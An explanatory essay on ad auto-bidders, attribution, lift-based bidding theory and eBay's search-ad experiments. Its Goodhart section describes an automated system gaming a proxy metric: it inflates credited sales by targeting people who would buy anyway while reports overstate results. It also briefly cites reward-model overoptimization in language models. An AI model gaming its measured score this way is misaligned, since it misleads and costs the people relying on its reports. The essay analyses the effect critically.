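# Automated ad bidders and sales that would have happened anyway

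## What automated bidders maximize and how sales are credited to ads

In automated bidding, software decides how much an advertiser offers for each chance to show an ad. Online ad space is sold through auctions, one for every search page or web page with room for an ad, and there are too many for a person to price by hand. The advertiser states a goal, typically as many sales as possible for a given amount of money, and the software (an auto-bidder) sets each bid using predictions learned from past results. More than 80% of Google's advertisers already used automated bidding in 2021, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*.

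The sales in that goal are those that a tracking rule assigns to an ad. The count includes both buyers whom the ad persuaded and buyers who would have bought without any ad, and it doesn't show which are which. How much this matters depends on how the sales are counted and how the software uses the count.

### From a search to a credited sale

In an example from Google's *About attribution models*, a customer looking for somewhere to eat in Italy searches for "restaurant tuscany", then "restaurant florence", then "three star restaurant florence", and finally "three star restaurant abigaille florence". Each time she clicks an ad for Ristorante Abigaille, and after the fourth click she reserves a table. Her last query is a brand search, meaning it contains the advertiser's name.

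Each of the four searches sets off an auction in which the restaurant bids against other advertisers for a place on the page. The restaurant usually pays only if she clicks its ad. When she does, Google Ads normally adds an identifier to the web address she lands on, and a piece of code on the restaurant's site, called a tag, stores it. A tag on the site's confirmation page then sends a record of the reservation to Google, which matches it to the earlier click. The reservation is a conversion, which means any action an advertiser wants, such as a purchase, a sign-up or an app install.

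The record now contains some clicks, a reservation and the time of each, but not what she would have done without the fourth ad. She had typed the restaurant's name, and an unpaid link to its site was probably a little further down the same page.

### Credited and incremental conversions

A credited conversion ("attributed" in the industry) is one that the tracking rule assigns to an ad. An incremental conversion is one that would not have happened without the ad. The table shows four people, on the assumption that everyone who sees the ad clicks it.

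| Person | Sees the ad? | Would buy without it? | Buys? | Credited conversions | Incremental conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose each click costs $5 and each sale brings $8 of profit before advertising. The advertiser's report shows $10 spent and $16 of profit from two sales, a gain of $6. But Ana would have bought anyway, so the ads added only $8 for the $10 spent, a loss of $2.

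*Incrementality Bidding & Attribution*, written at Netflix by Lewis and Wong (2022), states the same point as a rule. An ad is worth buying when its effect on the chance of a conversion, multiplied by the profit from a conversion, exceeds the ad's cost. The corresponding price is the cost per incremental action, which is $10 in the table, compared with $5 per credited conversion.

Two more quantities go with these. The baseline rate is the probability that a person converts if no ad appears, and lift is the probability with the ad minus the baseline rate. Ana and Ben both buy after seeing the ad and only Ana would have bought without it, so for the pair the baseline rate is 50% and the lift is 50 percentage points. (Lewis and Wong use "lift" for the ad's effect divided by the baseline. They advise against deciding by that ratio, since 1,000 extra sales are worth the same on top of 1,000 as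 on top of 10,000.)

No one can look up the values in the table's third column, because Ana cannot both see the ad and not see it. An advertiser can instead run a holdout test, which withholds the ad from a randomly chosen group and compares that group's sales with everyone else's. Attribution is simpler because it "counts rather than tests", as Rijo (2026) puts it in *Explaining incrementality*.

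### The rules that assign credit

An attribution rule determines which ad gets credit for a conversion. The simplest one in common use, last click, gives all the credit to the last ad the buyer clicked. In the restaurant example, the ad on the brand search gets 100% and the three earlier ads get nothing. The version in Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website traffic, also ignores visits in which people type the site's address themselves. In an example from Google's *Advertising and attribution*, a person clicks a search ad, later comes to the site directly and buys, and the search ad keeps all the credit.

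An ad can also earn credit without a click. Google's *View-through conversion window* defines a view-through conversion as one in which a person sees an ad, does not interact with it and later converts. Video ads have an intermediate case, in which someone watches at least 10 seconds of the ad and converts on the website within three days. Google counts these conversions when it sets bids for video campaigns.

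Any rule for crediting sales to ads needs a cut-off, which Google calls the conversion window. The default is 30 days after a click, according to Google's *About conversion windows*. In Google's 2024 documentation, the default after a view was one day, and advertisers could choose a window of 1 to 90 days depending on the source of the conversion. In August 2026, Google replaced the fixed three-day window for video views in Google Analytics with a range of 1 to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Google Analytics drops the fixed 3 day engaged view conversion window* (2026). A longer window generally increases the number of credited conversions, even if no additional customers buy anything.

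Google's default for most conversions is now data-driven attribution, in which a statistical model splits the credit among the ads on a buyer's path. Google has withdrawn the older fixed formulas, such as equal shares for every ad, so advertisers using Google Ads can choose only the data-driven model or last click. By late 2022, automated bidding used the data-driven model more than any other, according to Huyi (2022), a product manager at Google.

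*Toward Improving Digital Attribution Model Accuracy*, by the Google researchers Sapp and Vaver, describes a common method for crediting sales to ads. The software compares the conversion rates of two groups of people whose paths are identical except that one group's paths include a particular ad. The difference between the rates is the ad's provisional credit. After doing this for every event on the path, the software rescales the credits so that they add up to the number of conversions.

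The comparison is flawed because nobody assigned the ads at random. *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution* (Shender, Amini and colleagues, 2020), also from Google, gives the example of a search for "sneakers". People who make that search are more likely to buy sneakers than people who don't, but the search did not make them want sneakers. An ad that appears on the search is therefore also associated with purchases, and data on observed paths cannot show how much of that association is due to the ad.

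Chen (2020), writing as a Google product manager in *Make every marketing dollar count with attribution and lift measurement*, said that Google's attribution model is "trained on and validated against incrementality experiments". Google says the version in Google Analytics compares people exposed to an ad with similar people in a holdback group, and is trained on randomized trials. If so, the model is not purely observational. But the credit in a particular account still comes from applying a fitted model to the advertiser's observed paths, not from withholding that advertiser's ads and measuring the effect. Google's help pages do not give the number or age of the trials, or the kinds of advertiser in them, so an outsider can't judge how well the results carry over.

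Rescaling an ad's estimated effect into credit can also introduce error, even when the estimate is perfect. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of buying without the ad and a 55% chance with it. Shender and colleagues describe two ways to turn this into credit. One reserves a share for the baseline, so the ad gets 5/55 of the sale, or about 0.09. The other divides the entire sale among the ads, so a lone ad gets 1. Google's public description doesn't make clear which method its product uses. Google says it uses each ad's learned contribution as a weight, but a weight could go into either formula.

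Sapp and Vaver mention a hope that unpaid events on the path to a sale, such as a direct visit to the site, will receive the credit for sales that would have happened anyway. Google Analytics credits a direct visit only when the path contains nothing else, so direct visits can't take credit away from ads. Clicks on unpaid search results can still receive some of the credit.

Ads can also get too little credit. In simulations by Sapp and Vaver, display ads (banners on other websites) prompted people to search for the brand or visit its site. The matching method missed much of the ads' value because it compared people who had taken the same later steps, and the ads worked by changing those steps.

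### How the auto-bidder sets a price

A typical auto-bidder predicts the probability that showing the ad, or a user clicking it, will lead to a credited conversion. It multiplies that probability by what a conversion is worth to the advertiser. Then it scales its bids so that total spending fits the budget, or so that the average cost per credited conversion meets the advertiser's target CPA (cost per action).

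With a target CPA of $10, a bidder would start at 50 cents for a click with a 5% chance of a credited conversion and at $2 for a click with a 20% chance. If conversions then cost $8 on average, the bidder can bid more. Google publishes no formula, but its *About Target CPA bidding* describes the same logic. The system sets a bid from the target and the likelihood of a conversion, and lets some conversions cost more than the target and others less as long as the average meets the target.

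The signals Google lists for the prediction include device, location, time of day, the exact text of the query, and whether the person is on a remarketing list (people who have already visited the advertiser's site). Google gives the example of a clothing shop whose bids may change because someone put a product in a shopping cart last week and is "more likely to want to buy it soon". On display ads, the signals include how far the person got toward completing a purchase. These signals are good predictors of buying, but they may not predict whether an ad will sway someone, and the prediction step does not require estimating that.

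Google's name for its conversion-based auto-bidders is Smart Bidding, and there are four strategies:

- Maximize conversions spends the whole budget on as many conversions as possible.
- Target CPA seeks as many conversions as possible at the average cost the advertiser sets.
- Maximize conversion value spends the whole budget too, but counts the money value of each conversion.
- Target ROAS seeks as much conversion value as possible at a set return on ad spend.

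Google began introducing these labels in June 2026. Target CPA was previously called "Maximize conversions with a Target CPA", and Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding* describes the change as one of name only. A later change, on August 17, 2026, did affect how campaigns bid. Before then, a campaign limited by its budget might have a target of $10 but pay $5 per conversion. According to Google, such campaigns now move toward the $10 unless the advertiser lowers the target. These strategies also run inside Performance Max, a campaign type that spreads one budget across Google's ad channels.

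All of these automated bidders measure results by the "Conversions" column in the advertiser's account. The advertiser chooses which actions the column includes. The attribution rule and the conversion window determine how much credit each ad gets in that column, and Google tells advertisers that their choice of attribution model will affect how the software optimizes their bids.

### What keeps learning

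Google sets a new bid for every auction. It says that Smart Bidding updates its algorithms "continuously", draws on results for individual queries across the whole account, and weighs recent against older data according to how long a business's customers take to buy. Google does not say how often it retrains the prediction model itself.

Engineering papers describe how fast such systems need to work. Lewis and Wong wanted a bidder that could compute a bid in under 10 milliseconds, handle more than 10 billion auctions a day and update its model several times an hour. Shender and colleagues wanted attribution results roughly daily, so that bids could follow them. They also explain that learning this fast is difficult because an ad that ran at 10 in the morning and has led to no sale by 6 in the evening may still lead to one. In their toy example, a system that treats the evening's data as final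 estimates that one type of ad has no effect, but four hours later it estimates that the same type brings 50% more conversions.

The predictions change as the system learns, and so does the split of credit where the data-driven model is in use. The list of actions that count, the window, the attribution rule and the target stay as the advertiser set them, and Google says it will not adjust targets or budgets on its own. Google does not disclose the form of the prediction model, the weight of each signal or what share of credit, if any, goes to the baseline. Meta's system may work differently, since Meta runs its own auctions and auto-bidder for Facebook and Instagram. It now offers an incremental attribution setting meant to count only the sales that ads cause.

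If the auto-bidder for the restaurant in Florence learns to bid high on searches containing the name Abigaille, credited reservations go up and the average cost of each one goes down, but the dining room may be no fuller than before. The software has increased the count in the "Conversions" column, which is what it is rewarded for, and the owner has paid for customers who were already coming. Is a system that favors people who were already going to buy exploiting the way it is measured, or only following its instructions?

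## Why a bidder scored on credited sales favours people already likely to buy

The auto-bidder for the restaurant in Florence starts from the predicted chance of a credited conversion. Xu, Shao and colleagues (2016) argue in *Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* that this is the wrong starting point. Most of them worked at Yahoo, which ran a demand-side platform, a service that buys ads in auctions for advertisers.

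Xu and colleagues write p for the probability that a person converts if the ad appears and Δp for the lift, the increase in that probability due to the ad. The baseline probability, without the ad, is therefore p − Δp. Advertisers usually bid in proportion to p, which the paper calls value-based bidding. But the advertiser gets the baseline conversions whether or not it buys the ad, so a useful bid would be proportional to Δp, which the paper calls lift-based bidding.

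In the paper's example, user a converts with probability 0.04 if she sees the ad and 0.03 if she doesn't. For user b, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.001. The advertiser pays the platform $100 per credited conversion, and the highest rival bid for each person is $3.50.

A value-based bidder offers $4 for user a and $2 for user b, so it wins only user a. The advertiser can expect 0.04 conversions from user a and 0.001 from user b, or 0.041 in total. A lift-based bidder that offers $200 times the lift bids $2 for user a and $3.80 for user b, so it wins only user b. The advertiser can then expect 0.03 conversions from user a and 0.02 from user b, or 0.050 in total. The ad costs $3.50 either way, because the winner of a second-price auction pays the highest losing bid. Without ads, the advertiser could expect 0.031 conversions, so lift-based bidding adds 0.019 and value-based bidding adds 0.010.

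The platform expects to earn more from the worse choice. At $100 per credited conversion, it expects $4 in revenue from showing the ad to user a and $2 from user b. Showing the ad costs it $3.50, so it expects to make 50 cents on user a and lose $1.50 on user b.

### Why the more useful bidder looks more expensive

Xu and colleagues generalize the example with two platforms that bid for the same advertiser. One bids α × p and the other bids β × Δp, where α and β are constants. They assume that each auction is for a different person, nobody else bids, and the last ad shown gets all the credit.

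The value-based platform wins a person when α × p is greater than β × Δp, or equivalently when Δp/p is less than α/β. The ratio Δp/p is the share of a person's credited conversions that are incremental, which is 25% for user a and 95% for user b. The lift-based platform wins everyone whose share is above α/β.

Theorem 1 follows from this. If α and β are set so that both platforms get the same number of credited conversions, the lift-based platform produces more incremental ones. Theorem 2 concerns cost. The value-based platform pays its rival's bid, β × Δp, for each person it wins. That is less than α × p, so its average cost per credited conversion is below α. The lift-based platform pays α × p for each person it wins, or exactly α per credited conversion, so its reported cost is higher even though it produces more incremental conversions.

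The exact costs depend on the assumption that the two platforms are each other's only competition, but which platform has the lower cost per credited conversion does not. A bidder with a fixed budget gets the most credited conversions by buying the highest probability of purchase per dollar, so a bidder that weighs anything else, including lift, will generally get fewer. An advertiser who compares the two platforms by cost per credited conversion will therefore tend to drop the better one. Training that rewards a low cost per credited conversion likewise pushes a learning system towards people already likely to buy.

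### Competing to be the last ad

The usual bid takes for granted that the platform will get the credit if a conversion happens. Xu and colleagues point out that a rational platform would bid

p × CPA × P(credit given a conversion),

where CPA is the payment per credited conversion. The last factor gives the platform a reason to look for people who are about to buy, since no other ad is likely to come between its own and the purchase. If two people have the same p and the same lift, the one closer to the checkout is worth more to the platform and no more to the advertiser.

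One remedy is to set the probability of credit to Δp/p, so that p cancels out of the same formula and the rational bid becomes CPA × Δp. Theorems 3 and 4 show that only credit proportional to Δp/p aligns a rational platform's bids with lift. Under any other rule, a lift-based rival yields more conversions for the same credit, but costs more. Lewis and Wong also recommend credit proportional to Δp/p, which reserves a share of each sale for the baseline. Applying it requires an estimate of Δp, which an ordinary record of clicks and sales does not contain.

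Ron Berman, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, has analyzed the competition for credit as a game between publishers, sites such as Google and Facebook that show ads. The model in a draft of his paper *Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2015) includes consumers who buy regardless of advertising and consumers whom ads can persuade. The publishers may know which consumers are which, but the advertiser does not. Each publisher earns a commission on the conversions credited to it, and each additional ad costs it more than the last.

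In this model, an ad shown to someone certain to buy affects which publisher collects the commission, but not the number of sales. Both publishers show such ads anyway. The number of ads they show grows with the square root of the commission, and with the square root of the share of credit that a little more advertising would win from the rival. Because both advertise equally, they split the credit evenly. Once the baseline is high enough, people certain to buy see more ads than persuadable people do.

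Berman compares last-touch credit with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each publisher its average marginal contribution. Under that rule, publishers show no ads to people who are certain to buy anyway. But the calculation requires the conversion rate of people who saw no ads, and software that sets this rate to zero will again credit publishers with sales that would have happened without ads.

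In the draft, Berman also looks for the effect in data from a British car-rental campaign that reached 13.4 million people through eight publishers in the spring of 2013. People who saw the ads converted at 0.045%, compared with 0.010% for everyone else. When Berman estimated each publisher's effect from the combinations of publishers people had seen, none had a statistically significant positive effect and several had negative ones. A separate calculation based on the Shapley value moved more than 1,000 of the 6,030 credited conversions to the baseline. Berman reads this as evidence of baseline exploitation, but warns that the data are aggregated and that the ads were not assigned at random. The negative estimates also don't fit this reading well, because a publisher that picks likely buyers should look more effective than it is, so the campaign is weak evidence either way.

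*Beyond the Last Touch* (Berman, 2018), the later version, leaves out the certain buyers and still finds that last-touch credit leads to too many ads. In its model, an advertiser bids for space on two publishers, and a second ad adds less than the first. Last-touch credits the earlier publisher with every conversion that directly follows its ad, and deducts the second ad's reduced effect from the later publisher's credit. The advertiser then bids too much for the earlier ad. Last-touch can therefore waste money even when nobody would have bought without advertising, so subtracting baseline sales would not eliminate all the waste.

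### When credited sales are a harmless proxy

If Δp/p is the same for everyone, bids proportional to p are also proportional to Δp, so the software still buys the right ads in the right order. For example, if a quarter of the credited conversions are incremental in every group of customers, a target CPA of $10 means paying $40 per incremental conversion. An advertiser who finds that too expensive can lower the target.

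The proxy is misleading when the ratio varies, and most misleading when the people with the highest p have the lowest ratio. Xu and colleagues' theorems don't establish that they do, but there is good reason to expect it. A person's p is the sum of a baseline and a lift. Baselines can differ enormously between someone who has never heard of a restaurant and someone who has just typed its name, while ad effects, as Lewis and Wong note, tend to be small. Sorting people by p will therefore mostly sort them by baseline.

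Interest and persuadability can also go together. An ad for running shoes is wasted on most people who never run, but it may persuade someone who has compared three pairs this week to buy. Among people with a low or middling chance of buying (p), p may therefore be a fair guide to lift, the increase in that chance caused by the ad. It can't be a good guide near the top, because someone with a 95% chance of buying without the ad has only 5 percentage points left to gain.

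### An invented example with brand searches

The numbers in this example are invented. A shop can buy clicks from brand searchers, who typed the shop's name, or from new searchers, who typed only the kind of product they want.

| | Brand searchers | New searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per click | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Buy with the ad | 20% | 3% |
| Buy without the ad | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| Clicks for $1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
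| Credited sales | 400 | 30 |
| Incremental sales | 8 | 25 |
| Cost per credited sale | $2.50 | $33.33 |
| Cost per incremental sale | $125 | $40 |

Brand clicks are 13 times as good a purchase when measured by credited sales, but about a third as good when measured by incremental sales. A bidder set to get the most conversions for $1,000 will spend all of it on brand clicks if there are enough of them, and the shop will sell 8 more items than it would have with no ads.

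There are usually not enough people already likely to buy, because only so many people search for a shop by name. The bidder's next step depends on its target.

### What an average-cost target does

A target CPA limits only the average cost per conversion, so engineers who build such bidders track the room left under the limit. *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (2026) calls this room the CPA slack and defines it as the target times the number of conversions so far, minus the money spent so far.

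Suppose the shop sets a target of $10 per credited sale and only 1,000 brand clicks are available. They cost $500 and bring 200 credited sales. The target would allow spending $2,000 for that many sales, so the slack is $1,500.

Each credited sale to a new searcher costs $33.33, which is $23.33 above the $10 target. The $1,500 of slack therefore covers about 64 such sales before the average cost per credited sale reaches the target.

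| | Spending | Credited sales | Incremental sales | Cost per credited sale | Cost per incremental sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand clicks | $500 | 200 | 4 | $2.50 | $125 |
| New-searcher clicks | $2,143 | 64 | 54 | $33.33 | $40 |
| Total | $2,643 | 264 | 58 | $10 | $46 |

The shop's report shows 264 sales at an advertising cost of $10 each. The ads actually produced about 58 sales, at about $46 each. If each sale brings $30 of profit before advertising, the shop has lost about $900, although based on the report it would appear to have gained about $5,300.

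Even so, most of the money went to useful ads. The brand clicks cost little and earned a great deal of credit, which let the bidder pay for new customers it could not otherwise have afforded under a $10 target. If the shop excluded brand searches and kept the target, the bidder would also stop buying new-searcher clicks. With a target of $33.33 and no brand clicks, the reported cost would more than triple, but the cost per incremental sale would fall from $46 to $40.

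A stricter rule would do worse here. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) contrasts the average-cost bidder with one that buys an ad only if that ad's own expected cost per conversion is below a limit. With a limit of $10, such a bidder would buy only the brand clicks, spending $500 for 4 incremental sales.

The bidder can buy more conversions while its average cost is below the target, so it maximises conversions by using up that slack. In the model of *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (2023), the average cost always ends up exactly at the target. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) concludes that, with the average held at the target, maximising conversions is the same as maximising spending. A real campaign's average cost can stay below the target if the campaign runs out of budget or people to advertise to.

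The mechanism also depends on an auction in which the winner pays less than it bid. To win new searchers at $1 a click, the bidder has to bid as if a credited sale were worth $33.33. At that rate it would bid $6.67 for a brand click but still pay 50 cents, because the price depends on the competition. Google's search auction works broadly this way. Berman's 2018 paper quotes Google as telling advertisers that they pay at most what is needed to hold the ad's position. If winners paid their own bids, a bidder that applied one multiplier everywhere would pay the same per credited conversion in every group it won. Under a $10 target, brand clicks would then cost the shop $2 each, leaving no savings to offset more expensive conversions in other groups.

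### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, of the relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

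- Regressional: choosing cases with a high proxy also chooses cases in which the proxy overstates the goal.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to unusual values leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the system breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with its own goals or with a reward tied to the proxy, brings about the collapse.

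The preference for likely buyers is mainly a regressional Goodhart effect, in which selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. For an ad that gets full credit, the proxy is p, the probability that a person who sees the ad buys, and the goal is Δp, the amount by which the ad raises that probability. The difference is the baseline rate, the probability that the person would have bought without the ad. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an "ignored additional cause", in which something other than the goal also raises the metric, and they say it can make the regressional effect worse.

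How much worse depends on how widely the baseline varies. Suppose baseline rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across people, lift has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the two are unrelated (these numbers are invented too). The best straight-line prediction of lift from p then has a slope of 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01, so a person whose p is 10 points above average has a predicted lift only about 0.1 points above average. If lift tends to fall as the baseline rises, choosing people with high p can select for below-average lift.

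*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Moving the invented shop's $1,000 from new searchers to brand searchers loosely fits the strong form, since credited sales rise from 30 to 400 while incremental sales fall from 25 to 8. Under the average-cost target, pursuing more credited sales also increased incremental sales, but at a price the report concealed. The same proxy can therefore do harm or some good, depending on the constraint used with it.

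The adversarial category also applies in part, because an auto-bidder is an agent that someone else has given a metric to maximise. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "cobra effect" for failures of incentives, after a story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their non-causal version, the agent selects strongly for high values of the metric without changing how the metric arises. A bidder does this when it looks for people with a high p. It has no goal opposed to the advertiser's, and it needn't represent the difference between credited and incremental sales.

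Selection describes only part of what the bidder does. When the restaurant's bidder buys the click on a search for Abigaille, a reservation that would have gone uncredited is credited, but the reservation itself is unchanged. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, where someone changes the metric without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters test scores. The bidder doesn't falsify anything, since the click and the reservation both took place, but buying the ad does cause the credit. Bidding to be the last ad before a sale is even more like the teacher's case.

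The boundaries between the categories of Goodhart's law are not settled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on training language models against a learned score, classes a parallel case as causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the learned score may come to reward length, even though choosing longer answers doesn't then improve quality. Similarly, brand searches and purchases go together because both come from an existing wish to buy.

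### Why more data does not correct it

Unlike ordinary prediction error, the gap between p and Δp does not shrink as the system sees more examples, because every example is of someone who saw an ad. Suppose that at two shops, everyone who searches for the brand sees an ad and 20% of them buy. Without the ad, 19.6% would have bought at the first shop and 2% at the second. Both shops' logs would still look the same, since they record only people who saw an ad, a fifth of whom bought. A billion more rows would make the 20% estimate more precise but would not help the system tell the two shops apart.

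Xu and colleagues note that logs cannot record an ad's true lift, so a model cannot learn it directly. They also found that most conversions in their campaigns, usually over 90%, came from people the platform had not shown any of the advertiser's ads beforehand. A model trained only on people who saw ads misses all of these conversions. They trained their model on everyone and estimated lift as the difference between its predictions with and without one more ad in a person's history. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the model generalizes from people who saw ads to people who didn't, but the resulting bids produced more conversions than value-based bids in a randomized field test.

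The system also can't simply compare people who saw the ad with people who didn't. Lewis and Wong list several reasons why the two groups differ: some people are more likely to buy in the first place, marketers target them, rival advertisers compete for the same people, and those who spend more time online both see more ads and do more of everything else. The bidder's past decisions also skew the comparison, because logs collected under an earlier bidding strategy overrepresent the auctions it won (Moriwaki, Hayakawa and colleagues, *Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System*, 2020). A bidder that wins nearly every brand search leaves almost nobody who missed the ad to compare with, and the few searches it loses may be unusual.

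Measuring how many sales ads caused requires withholding some ads at random, as in a holdout test. To limit the cost, Lewis and Wong propose randomizing individual bids rather than whole users, and doing so mostly where the ad's value is uncertain. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes a deployed targeting system with a permanent exploration policy, which keeps some randomness in who receives which treatment to provide comparison data for later models.

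Measuring an ad's effect by withholding it takes longer when the effect is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the invented shop would need about 156,000 brand searchers in each group, but only about 430 new searchers. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) describes large advertisers as choosing between attribution data, which arrive almost immediately but are causally biased, and experimental results, which are delayed and cover only some channels and periods. A model that updates several times an hour will use mostly attribution data.

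Scoring a bidder on credited sales also penalizes it for running the experiment. When the invented shop withholds an ad from a brand searcher, it loses 0.004 of a sale on average and saves 50 cents. The bidder's score falls by 0.2 of a credited sale, 50 times as much. Because exploration lowers the bidder's score by far more than it hurts the shop, the advertiser or the platform has to require it.

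## Experiments that switched search ads off, from eBay onward

An advertiser can withhold its ads from a whole region or search engine instead of from individual people. eBay did this on a large scale in 2012 and 2013. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, working at eBay's research lab, reported the results in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2014), which *Econometrica* published in 2015.

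eBay bought ads on brand searches, such as "ebay shoes", and on non-brand searches, which name only a product, such as "cell phone" or "used gibson les paul" (a guitar). It tested the two separately.

### Searches for eBay by name

In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on brand searches on Yahoo and on Microsoft's search engine, which Blake and colleagues call MSN, but kept buying them on Google. Total clicks from MSN to eBay, through ads and unpaid links, fell by 5.6%. After the researchers used clicks from Google to adjust for seasonal changes, the drop was 0.5%.

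This is the source of the often-repeated figure that eBay kept 99.5% of its traffic. The paper calls it 99.5% of the "forgone" clicks, which sounds like a share of the clicks on ads. According to a footnote, however, the missing 0.5% is a share of all clicks and equals about 1.5% of the ad clicks. So out of every 300 clicks, about 100 had been on ads, and without the ads roughly 98.5 of those 100 arrived through unpaid links. Some of the remaining 1.5 may have come from people who typed eBay's address instead, which the test could not detect.

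The estimate is reported with more decimals than its precision justifies. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4% of all clicks to a gain of about 3%. A 4% loss would equal about 12% of the ad clicks.

eBay repeated the test on Google in July 2012, and total traffic from Google fell by 3%. By then eBay was running no brand ads on other search engines, so it had no control group. The authors expect that a good one would have reduced the figure, as it had on MSN.

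Both tests counted clicks. To look for an effect on sales, eBay stopped its brand ads on Google in eight of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random, in January 2013. The *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015) puts the effect of keeping the ads at −0.1% of sales, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. That rules out a large benefit but not a gain of 1%, and without a spending figure for Germany, the authors couldn't determine whether such a gain would have covered the cost of the ads. The evidence against eBay's brand ads therefore comes mainly from the clicks, which showed that people who typed eBay's name still reached the site. They presumably went on to buy what they had come for.

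### Searches for products

Ads are more likely to make a difference on non-brand searches, since someone looking for a used guitar may not know that eBay sells them. To test this, Blake and colleagues used a Google feature that let advertisers set bids by location. They randomly picked 133 of the 210 US market areas originally drawn up for television, divided them into groups of 68 and 65 whose past sales had moved together, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads. eBay then stopped all non-brand ads in the group of 68 for 60 days.

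Credited sales, which eBay defined as purchases within 24 hours of a click on a Google ad, fell by more than 72% in those areas. Some remained because Google and eBay sometimes got a user's location wrong. Total sales barely changed. The ads had been adding an estimated 0.66% to total sales, with a 95% interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%, so the effect is not distinguishable from zero.

Many of the credited sales would evidently have happened without the ads. The paper omits the dollar amounts to protect eBay's data, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the credited sales the ads caused.

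### What eBay got for its money

Blake and colleagues define the return on ad spending as the revenue the ads added, divided by their cost, minus 1. They used public figures of $2,881 million for US revenue in 2012 and $51 million a year for spending on search ads. A 0.66% increase is worth about $19 million, or 37 cents for each dollar spent, a return of −63%. The ads would have had to increase revenue by about 1.8% to break even.

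The 95% interval for the return runs from −124% to −3%. A return below −100% would mean that the ads reduced revenue. The authors conclude that the ads lost money, but that conclusion depends on a rough estimate of spending. The estimate is a monthly Google bill, reported in the press in 2010, multiplied by 12, and it doesn't separate brand ads from the non-brand ads in the test. If eBay spent 5% less than this estimate, the interval would include breaking even.

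A second calculation, which doesn't use the public totals, supports the conclusion. It compares revenue with spending across areas and days, and estimates that each dollar of ads brought in about 20 cents. Its interval also excludes breaking even. The experiment understates the effect because errors in location let some people in the switched-off areas still see ads, but these errors don't seem large enough to change the conclusion. Scaling 0.66% up to allow for the remaining 28% of credited sales gives about 0.9%, half of what eBay needed.

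The authors then asked what an analyst without an experiment would have concluded from the months before the test.

| Method | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Regression of revenue on ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same regression, controlling for area and date | 1,632% |
| Experiment | −63% |
| Experiment, calculated in dollars | −80% |

(The paper's introduction gives the second figure as "over 1,400%".) The regressions overstate the ads' effect because eBay paid for each click, whereas a newspaper ad costs the same however readers respond. When more people want to shop, more of them search, click on ads and buy, so spending and sales rise together even if the ads do nothing. Controlling for area and date removes some of this bias, but not the part caused by day-to-day changes in how much people in a particular area want to shop.

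Counting credited sales, which neither regression does, involves the same mistake. The paper quotes Google's March 2013 advice to advertisers, which was to take the revenue from "sales made via your AdWords advertising" (AdWords is now Google Ads), subtract the cost of the ads and divide by that cost. This calculation treats every credited sale as one that would not have happened without the ads.

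### Which customers responded

The effect of the ads varied with how often and how recently people had bought from eBay. The ads brought in new users, and people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year bought more when they saw ads. Among people who had bought at least three times, the estimated effect was close to zero. The ads also had no visible effect on people who had bought within the past 60 days, but they had a clear effect on those who had not bought anything for more than a year.

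Frequent buyers still accounted for most of eBay's ad spending. People who bought more than 50 times a year arrived through an ad for only about 4% of their purchases, but they bought so often that this produced many clicks. eBay was paying mostly for clicks by people who would have bought anyway, so the ads could lose money overall even though they worked on some customers.

The share of credited sales that the ads actually caused was therefore lowest among the people most likely to buy without them, so credited sales overstate the ads' effect most for this group. Blake and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the effect across 378 product categories. They conclude that search ads work by telling people something they didn't know, in this case that eBay has the thing they want.

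The results, including the −63%, cover only the test period, but a new customer who signed up because of an ad may buy for years. The authors did not calculate how much customers would have to buy later to recover the loss. They argue that any long-term benefit must be small because eBay spent most of the money on people who already knew it well. This argument is convincing for regular customers, but it doesn't settle how much the new ones are worth.

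### Lost clicks and lost sales

In July 2011, a year before eBay's test, Google published a far more favourable estimate of search ads' effect. *Studies Show Search Ads Drive 89% Incremental Traffic* (Chan and Van Alstine, 2011) analysed more than 400 cases in which advertisers paused their search ads. It used a statistical model of how clicks vary with ad spending to estimate that 89% of ad clicks were incremental, meaning that clicks on unpaid results would not have replaced them. A later Google study of phone users, Lysen's *Incremental Clicks Impact of Mobile Search Advertising* (2013), estimated 88% across 327 advertisers.

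Google sells the ads, and its estimate relies on a model instead of a randomly chosen comparison group, but eBay's data are partly consistent with it. When eBay stopped its non-brand ads, about 58% of the lost ad clicks were not replaced by other clicks, though sales hardly changed.

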